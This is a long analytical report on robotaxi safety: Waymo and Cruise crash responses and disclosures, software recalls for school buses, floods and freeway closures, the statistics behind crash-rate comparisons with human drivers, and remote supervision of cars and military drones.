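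A cap on fleet size limits how many cars can fail together, but it also limits the service. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, as Waymo claims, a cap may also reduce everyday road safety. Koopman and Cummings told Reuters that they favor extra permit requirements above a certain size, and SFMTA wants planning duties to grow with the fleet. This seems better than a fixed cap, because a company that can show it can clear 2,000 cars from the streets should not have to stop at 500. California's utilities commission (CPUC) began considering further safety protocols in April 2026, and *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

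Drills with the city are the only way to test most of this before a disaster. Koopman suggested in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that Waymo hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite officials. SFMTA wants tabletop exercises, and exercises on the road where a city asks for them. These exercises take staff time and require companies to share the location and length of past stoppages, information Waymo treats as confidential.

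A drill might well have exposed the hotline problem, which had already appeared six months before the blackout. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same line and got an effective response only after the mayor sent a text. SFMTA has found that companies cooperate most when a permit decision is pending, which is a good argument for making a successful drill a condition of the permit.

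## Responding to a crash and correcting the fleet

A company can also rehearse its response to one of its cars hitting a person. The steps come in much the same order at every company. The car detects the impact and either stays where it is or moves. Remote staff call the emergency services, look after anyone aboard and save the recordings. The company then reports the crash, finds the cause, restricts or repairs the fleet, and checks that the repair worked. Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, mishandled both moving the car and reporting the crash. Waymo seems to handle the first hours better, but several of the problems it repaired have recurred.

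### A child hit in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and was crossing quickly in front of that car, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately in its lane. She fell, then walked to the curb. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the side of the street, where it stayed until the police came. The girl reported minor injuries.

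The car stayed still until a person had taken charge, which is the right order. Moving a car that has just hit someone is safe only if nobody is under it or against it, and its sensors may cover those areas poorly. Blocking a 25 mph street for a few minutes does little harm by comparison.

A 911 call normally goes to dispatchers near the caller, so a remote assistant in Michigan who reports a crash in another state needs a direct way to reach the center that covers the car's location. The dispatcher also has to know that no driver is at the scene to answer questions.

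Waymo said that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that its own model showed an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model assumes the human driver would also have started at 17 mph, so it doesn't show whether that speed was too fast. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for drop-off time and how Waymo responded after the impact (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so its speed inside the zone matters too.

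In its opening summary, NHTSA wrote that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the car and a school camera, placed her between two cars in a queue. Early accounts often contain errors like this, so a company should lock the recordings of the car and of the remote assistant's screen and calls before any routine deletion.

### Riders, police and fire crews

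A robotaxi has no driver who can turn around and see whether a passenger is hurt, so somebody has to ask over the speakers. In October 2026, a trailer scraped a stationary Waymo car in Atlanta, and the car's passenger went to a hospital with what Waymo called alleged minor injuries. (The Machine Record, a website that republishes crash reports, has the company's report under the title *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.) It would be sensible for one employee to stay on the line with the passenger while another talks to the dispatcher, because either call may last until the ambulance arrives.

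Fire crews need to be certain that the car will not move while they work beside or under it. California requires companies to give emergency services a plan that explains how to reach the remote staff, tell whether the ADS is engaged, disengage it and tow the car. A state law whose main duties took effect in July 2026 also requires a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. It lets police send the company a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

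After the police take charge, a remote assistant should move the car only with their permission, because the car's position is evidence and it may be shielding an injured person from traffic.

### Cruise and the pullover

In 2023, Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her at close to 19 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again on top of her leg. Firefighters had to lift the car to free her. She survived with severe injuries, and the driver who had hit her first fled.

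Exponent, an engineering firm, found that the software had failed to track the woman accurately and had classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to move the car out of the lane. One of the car's side cameras captured her legs, but the software did not keep track of them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without getting out to look.

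Cruise's remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, because the car began the pullover on its own. According to a timeline published in January 2024 by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, the remote assistance center got its first view of the crash about three minutes afterward, in a 14-second video sent by the car. The video was misleading because it showed the collision but ended before the pullover. Other employees found the dragging overnight in longer recordings.

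Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video without describing what it showed. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and the company kept giving journalists an account that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging.

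California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide.

Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. The penalties came later:

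| Date | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer reporting |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 fine; Cruise admitted filing a false report |

These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits and the public's trust did Cruise far more harm. The chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides for the public.

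There were two separate failures, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. The dragging was a failure of the fallback. Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane, but after contact with a person, or with something the car cannot identify, the safer default is to stay put until a human has confirmed that nobody is underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a crash. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, few companies would see such a collision in testing, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

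The incomplete disclosure would have been wrong even if the car had behaved perfectly. One named person should be responsible for what the company tells officials. That person should state the worst known fact in words rather than rely on a video, because officials may not notice what the company knows it shows. They should also correct earlier statements the same day if new evidence contradicts them.

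### What federal crash reports capture

Cruise filed its false report under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report a crash on a public road if the ADS was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. The deadline for the most serious crashes had been one day. Less serious crashes that cause more than $1,000 in property damage go into a monthly report.

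These categories do not track severity very closely. The Atlanta passenger alleged minor injuries, but the crash fell under the five-day rule because an ambulance took the person to a hospital. A month earlier, a car had rear-ended another stationary Waymo car in the city, and a passenger alleged a moderate injury. The Machine Record shows that Waymo filed that crash under the monthly rule.

A longer reporting deadline gives a company time to get its facts right, but regulators may need to act sooner. After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo sensibly told NHTSA the same day and filed the formal report five days later.

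The larger limitation is that the order covers only crashes. A car that passes a school bus while children are boarding, or drives through a construction site without touching anything, does not trigger a report. Regulators have to learn about these events from cameras, police, journalists or the company.

### How a software recall works

A recall in the United States is a manufacturer's formal statement that its product has a safety defect, along with a plan to fix it. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update them over the air, so it can carry out a recall without dealer visits or the usual letters to owners.

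Companies often repair their cars before issuing a recall. In 2025 Waymo recalled cars that could hit chains and gates, although it had repaired all of them by December 26, 2024, according to NHTSA. When no repair exists yet, a company can restrict where or when its cars drive as an interim remedy. NHTSA then requires an amended report describing the final remedy.

At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee can restrict service or order an urgent software change, and a Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. This is a good division because the Field Safety Committee can act on incomplete evidence without waiting for a legal conclusion.

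If incidents continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. The NTSB investigates causes in more depth, but its recommendations are not binding.

### School buses, before and after the fix

According to Waymo's filing on the school bus defect, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem began with a software release on August 20, 2025. An existing feature that kept Waymo's cars from obstructing buses began to send them past stopped school buses when the release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior.

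| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | First known case, found by Waymo's monitoring |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Field Safety Committee orders an urgent software change |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| December 2 | Safety Board decides to recall 3,067 vehicles |
| January 23, 2026 | NTSB opens its investigation |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

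The decision to change the software came 38 days after the first known case, and updating every car took another 18 days. Meanwhile, the Austin school district was collecting evidence from cameras on its buses, and by early December it had documented 19 violations. In one, according to the district's letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

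The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pickup and drop-off times. Waymo refused, saying its software fixes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. Waymo had given a similar assurance in a letter on November 5, and five of the 19 violations came after it, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo only began rolling out the urgent change on the day of the letter, so the assurance was either premature or about an earlier change that had not worked.

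Waymo's refusal to close the service for several hours a day is understandable, since school buses run during the morning rush, when people want taxis. But the company knew of the defect and could not yet show that it was fixed. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Either would have cost much less than closing.

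Education Week (2026) reports that the violations continued after the recall. NHTSA later found that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after November 17, when the remedy was supposedly complete. Austin alone had documented 14 by November 5. If NHTSA's total includes those, at least 15 more must have happened after November 17.

One reason may be that the recall addressed only one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, fewer than the violations Austin and Atlanta had reported. Changing how the software assesses obstruction would not have prevented the remote assistant's wrong answer on January 12. Waymo could therefore have repaired the defect described in the filing and still had cars passing school buses. School districts care about these violations whatever the cause, so a company should count all of them when it judges the repair.

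Waymo replied to the recall query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is real evidence of improvement, because even excluding the summer holidays the period covers about five months of school, and the 19 violations in Austin occurred in less than four. The evidence is strongest in Austin, where the buses have cameras. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car. Citations also undercount violations, since the first case in Waymo's filing did not lead to a citation. Waymo could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed.

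### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. The first followed an incident on April 20 in which an empty car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. Waymo responded the same day by restricting driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent remedy. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away, which the filing omits. Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets after the restrictions, so in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas.

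NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers six cases in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped most freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software to recognize construction zones better and slow down when it detected a possible one. It also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to return on June 25.

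*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. Waymo tightened its restrictions on November 6, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, so the November 9 incidents happened despite the new limits. Waymo tightened them again on November 10 and 11.

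On November 11, before it was clear whether that would work, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, under both its deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions taken after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and its ordinary street service continues. Waymo has also suspended freeway driving in its other cities.

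The ban seems justified. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents, but freeway workers often have only cones between them and traffic, and the company had already made one correction for this problem. The ban also covers only the type of road where the failures happened and leaves the rest of the service running.

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and resulted from a crash that TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* dates to May 8. A car had correctly stopped for an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the intersection ahead looked clear, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. The software had not retained the instruction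 once the officer was out of view. Waymo finished updating the fleet six months after the crash, on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Whether the fleet learns

The number of recalls is a poor measure of how well a company learns. Waymo filed most of these over events in which nobody was hurt, and treating each filing as a disgrace would give companies a reason to file fewer. Regulators should worry about how often the same behavior came back after a remedy, as it did with school buses, floods and freeway closures. The hand-signal update is too recent to judge.

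Cars in a driverless fleet share software, so many can make the same mistake before it is corrected, even though an often-claimed advantage of such fleets is that every car can learn from one car's mistake. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones five times on April 19, seven times on May 18 and three times each on November 5 and November 9. Those days account for 18 of the 24 incidents in the two sets of figures. If the entries on each day involved the same closure, blocking that stretch of road for the whole fleet after the first entry might have prevented up to 14 of them. The block would not need new software, only a person with the authority to impose it and a way to notice the first entry within minutes. Noticing the entry is the hard part, because a car that does not recognize a closure has nothing to trigger a request for help.

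Koopman asked whether the school bus behavior was new or had gone undetected in earlier versions. Waymo's filing indicates that it was new, a side effect of a release meant to improve something else. So a company has to test every release against all the faults it has already corrected, and safe miles and crash rates from an earlier version are weaker evidence about the current one. Koopman also wants something like the points on a human driver's license, so that repeated violations automatically force a company to stop driving or avoid certain conditions. The limit would need adjusting for fleet size, because 3,000 cars will collect more points than one person. But agreeing on a limit in advance would have spared Austin an argument with a company that was judging its own repair.

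If cars meet *n* stopped school buses after a repair and pass none of them, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. To show a rate under one in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a failure. Its fleet can probably collect those quickly during the school year, but the count has to restart after any release that changes how the cars respond to buses. The count should come from the cameras on the buses, because a car that fails to recognize a school bus will not record that it passed one.

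## Reading the safety record

Researchers compare crash rates to judge whether a fleet is safer than the drivers it replaces, because even a long list of recalls does not show this. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction is probably real and roughly that large, but the estimate depends on a few choices. One of them, how to count human crashes in San Francisco, can change the result by more than the statistical margin of error.

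### From crash reports to a rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, usually in millions. A company counts its own vehicles that crash, so the human rate should also count crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the lower number makes it look almost twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as it is.

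Differences in reporting are a bigger problem. Human drivers fail to report roughly a third of injury crashes and more than half of property-damage-only crashes to the police, while companies report even trivial contact. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records. If the fleet drove about 100 million miles in that time, as it did in the first half of 2026, it had about 8 crashes per million miles, roughly twice the human rate in police records. But in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and few people would call the police about a crash that minor.

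Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury-crash rate by 0.68. This raises the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo also adjusts the comparison for location. It uses crash and mileage records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence about the roads from which California barred Waymo's cars in November.

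### Waymo's own results

The main peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has since applied the same method to more miles. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in its newest release, and the ranges don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

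| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. The interval is widest for serious injuries because it is based on only three crashes, but even its lower end is a large reduction. It does not account for errors in the human benchmark.

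Waymo's claimed reduction in serious-injury crashes has risen with each recent release. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports Waymo's claim of a 90% reduction over 127 million miles. Waymo then claimed 92% over 170 million miles and, in its June 2026 release, 94% over 220 million. These percentages fit a count that stayed at about three crashes while the mileage grew. Human drivers would have had about 21 such crashes over the 100 million miles of early 2026, so adding none would be remarkable, and perhaps a little too good to be true. Waymo counts a crash in this category only when a police report confirms the injury and marks the others as unknown, so late reports could still raise the count.

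### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), tried a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes they kept. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%.

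This is the best outside evidence so far, though it is a preprint and relies on Waymo for the mileage and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. For *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read such descriptions. The model recognized only 7 of 26 crashes in which the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Human readers may do better, but they would be working from the same descriptions.

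The two sets of human injury rates agree closely in two cities once Waymo's underreporting correction is removed, and disagree badly in the third.

| City | Waymo's human benchmark, uncorrected | IIHS human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 per million miles | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

IIHS averaged the whole urban area around San Francisco, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but about 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided were in San Francisco. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco, with the usual correction, lowers the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. The true figure is presumably between the two.

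The airbag results would make a better headline than the injury figure because they depend less on this choice. Waymo did not correct them for underreporting, and the reduction is at least 77% in every city.

IIHS found only a 35% reduction in all crashes in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that uneven reporting may explain this, and the IIHS figures are consistent with that. Injury crashes make up 53% of human-driven crashes in San Francisco but 29% in Phoenix, as they would if San Francisco's police recorded fewer minor crashes.

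### Deaths

The 3/*n* limit used for school buses also works for deaths, with *n* as the number of miles driven without one. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used this reasoning. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet needed to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower.

Waymo passed 275 million miles in July 2026 and had probably reached about 350 million by the end of November. People have died in at least two crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. *Data*, an article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit the motorcyclist and its driver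 fled. Neither crash looks like Waymo's fault, but the method counts crashes regardless of fault, both for Waymo and for human drivers.

With two deaths, the requirement rises to about 580 million miles, which Waymo would reach around the start of 2028 if nobody else died. However, 1.09 is the wrong benchmark because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes rural roads and freeways. The IIHS data give a closer match, with 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on city streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six vehicles in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo is safer, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. A third fatal crash would raise the chance to 15%.

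Koopman and Cummings have both warned against making claims about deaths based on so little mileage. Waymo's own publications do not report a separate comparison for fatal crashes. The company instead cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful for finding weaknesses, but they cannot include fatal crashes that only an automated car would cause.

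### Fleets without a usable rate

Tesla had reported 17 robotaxi crashes by May 2026, far fewer than Waymo, but it has not published the driverless miles needed to compare their crash rates. Tesla's rate would be about the same as Waymo's raw rate of 8 per million miles if its cars had driven two million miles, and four times as high if they had driven half a million. Engadget notes that until this year Tesla asked regulators to withhold parts of its reports as confidential, so outsiders could not tell which crashes were serious. Some of the crashes now made public were minor, including two in which a robotaxi clipped another vehicle's mirror. Many of Tesla's cars also carried safety monitors, so even an accurate crash rate would partly reflect the monitors' performance.

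Zoox had ten crashes in the IIHS data that a person might have reported to the police, apparently all with a human driver aboard. Without mileage, they can't show how often its driverless cars crash. Baidu's Apollo Go is even harder to assess, because China has no public crash file like the American one. For driverless trucks, the main obstacle is low mileage. A truck company with no crashes over 250,000 miles has little evidence of safety yet, since at the IIHS rate for human drivers it would expect only one police-reported crash over that distance, and would have none 37% of the time by chance. Freeway trucks also need their own benchmark.

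Jang compared the types of crashes instead of their number, which made it possible to include every company without knowing its mileage. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers, and the same was probably true of crashes in which one car turns across another's path. This comparison helps to show where the software is relatively strong, but not which fleet is safer, because a company that crashed ten times as often with the same mix would get the same result. Waymo also accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in the sample.

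One company's safety record should not be used to judge another's. An earlier comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used mileage that Waymo and Cruise had reported to California. Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often than Waymo's.

The public data currently allow a comparison between Waymo and human drivers on city streets, but little else. A ranking of robotaxi companies by crash count would mostly reflect their size.

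### What the critics say

Streetsblog USA argues that the average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Some critics cited by Infobae say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an aging national fleet may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

Insurance claims address the second point fairly well. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the difference. Because these are liability claims, they are also a better guide to fault than a count of every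 crash.

Existing human drivers can fairly be criticized as a low standard for how safe a robotaxi ought to be. But a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis is choosing between them and those drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and say that beating human drivers does not make a fleet "safe".

Another objection is that Waymo drives on easier roads. Analysts have pointed to its restriction to mapped urban streets (Quartz, 2026). In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Nobody has published the miles driven at each speed limit, so it is unclear how much this matters. Time of day may put Waymo at a disadvantage, since night driving is riskier and 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Neither study adjusts for time of day. Waymo can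 also avoid some risk by pausing service in a flood while other people keep driving.

Empty cars are a more definite source of bias. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often automated and human crashes injure someone. It does not explain the airbag results, because the airbags work whether or not anyone is aboard. Empty driving also adds traffic. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, so someone who switches from driving to robotaxis may cause two miles of traffic for every mile traveled. On Waymo's figures, two of its miles still produce 64% fewer injury crashes than one human mile.

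In the IIHS data, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven ones. The estimate ranges from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the improvement is uncertain, but there is no sign of a large increase, despite some people's suspicion that robotaxis brake abruptly and get hit from behind.

Cumulative figures can also hide a bad software release. Waymo replies that dividing the miles into smaller groups weakens the statistics. That is true for deaths and serious injuries, but the fleet now drives enough miles to track ordinary injury crashes by quarter. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would have about 34 of these crashes on average, and usually between 23 and 47. A release that doubled the rate would produce about 68, so quarterly figures would reveal it.

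Koopman objects, according to Infobae, that company dashboards can serve as public relations and play down traffic jams and unusual failures. Crash rates don't include the illegal school bus passes, the entries into closed freeway lanes or the ambulance delayed by a stalled car. Waymo points out that its data include crashes in which someone hits one of its stopped cars, which answers the concern about collisions but not the one about ambulances. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, as police data do for human drivers, so it doesn't count a crash in which a robotaxi makes two other cars collide. Regulators need separate rates for these problems, such as violations per school bus encountered and minutes of blocked road per million miles.

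### The share that belongs to the remote staff

Waymo's cars drove all of these miles with remote assistants available, so the record reflects any crashes that the assistants' answers prevented or caused. The 82% therefore describes the combined performance of the software, the assistants, and the managers who decide where and when the cars drive. A company that bought the same software but hired fewer or less experienced assistants could not assume the same result.

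Waymo credits remote assistance with helping it expand safely, but it does not publish how often its vehicles request help or how many crashes followed an assistant's answer. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate how much remote assistants contribute to its safety record.

The federal crash reports do not help much, because companies report operators differently. Cruise listed a remote operator for its driverless cars, while Waymo lists no operator, although it has remote assistants. Jang found that selecting reports with no operator yields 455 Waymo crashes and one crash from another company. Teoh and colleagues want the form to state who or what was driving immediately before impact and to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. The form should also state whether an assistant answered a request in the minute before the crash, what the answer was and whether the car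 acted on it.

Even then, a simple comparison could mislead. Suppose 4 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes happened within a minute after an answer, and those minutes made up 0.5% of its driving. The crash rate in those minutes would be more than four times the average. That might mean the answers were bad, or only that cars ask for help in difficult places.

A company could test these explanations separately by showing assistants recorded scenes in which the right answer is known and counting their mistakes. It could then simulate what the car would have done with the right answer, with the wrong one and with none. Policy changes could also serve as tests. For example, Waymo has reduced how often its cars ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights, so it could compare near-misses and wrongly timed crossings before and after the change. It would need to compare similar intersections and measure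 both collisions and waiting times.

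## How armed forces supervise uncrewed systems

The pilot and sensor operator of an MQ-9 Reaper, an American surveillance and attack aircraft, sit side by side in a control station, often in Nevada, while the Reaper flies over another continent. The pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission. The sensor operator works the cameras and, during an attack, holds a laser on the target to guide the missile.

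Operating an unmanned aircraft takes many more people than its two-person crew. In 2011 the Air Force told the Los Angeles Times that keeping one Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, including mechanics and the analysts who watch the video. An F-16 fighter mission took fewer than 100, though it lasts hours rather than a day. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that the Air Force had set ten crews as the right number for one continuous patrol but was working with fewer.

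Ten two-person crews make 20 remote operators for each Reaper in flight. Waymo probably employs 300 or more remote assistance staff for about 1,600 moving cars, or about one for every five cars. On these rough figures, a Reaper in flight needs about a hundred times as many remote operators as a moving Waymo car.

### Delay, and a second crew

A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel to a geostationary satellite and back, so sending a command and receiving the picture that shows its effect takes at least half a second. Encryption, video compression and ground links typically bring the total to between one and two seconds. At 100 knots, roughly landing speed, an aircraft covers 50 to 100 meters in that time.

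A second crew near the runway therefore controls the aircraft by direct radio during takeoff and landing, and hands it over to the first crew once it is flying. The Air Force has begun to use automatic takeoff and landing over the satellite link instead, with software on the aircraft handling the continuous control. Mechanics and weapons loaders must still be at the airfield.

The delay matters less during an attack. The crew needs clearance from a commander or controller before firing, and if someone walks into view after launch, the sensor operator can often steer the missile away.

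Long observation does not guarantee a correct decision. On August 29, 2021, American forces followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours before a Reaper strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organization. The Air Force's inspector general blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. Unlike a remote assistant, who may make a mistake because a few seconds are too short to understand a street, the people watching in Kabul had hours, but they interpreted what they saw to fit a mistaken first idea.

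### When the link fails

A Reaper that loses its link cannot stop as a car can, so it follows a route that the crew has loaded in advance. The route usually leads to a holding area and then back toward the airfield, where the launch crew can reach the aircraft by direct radio. The aircraft cannot fire while the link is down, because its weapons need a command. While the link is working, the pilot has to keep updating the route, because one that was safe after takeoff may later lead into a mountain or need more fuel than the aircraft has left.

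The procedure also works only if the aircraft can still fly. In April 2006, the control console for an American border patrol aircraft, a close relative of the Reaper, froze in flight. The pilot moved to the neighboring console without first matching its levers to those on the frozen one, and one of them cut off the fuel. According to the NTSB's investigation, he saw the aircraft losing height, didn't know why, and shut down the link so that the aircraft would climb to 15,000 feet and follow its preset course. Without engine power it could not climb, and it crashed near Nogales, Arizona.

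In September 2009, a Reaper drone over Afghanistan stopped responding and flew toward the border with Tajikistan. An American fighter hit the drone's engine with a missile. The crew regained contact as the drone came down and steered it into a mountain.

Enemy action makes a preset route even less dependable. Jamming can block satellite navigation as well as the control link, leaving the aircraft unable to fix its position accurately. A predictable route home also makes the aircraft easier to shoot down.

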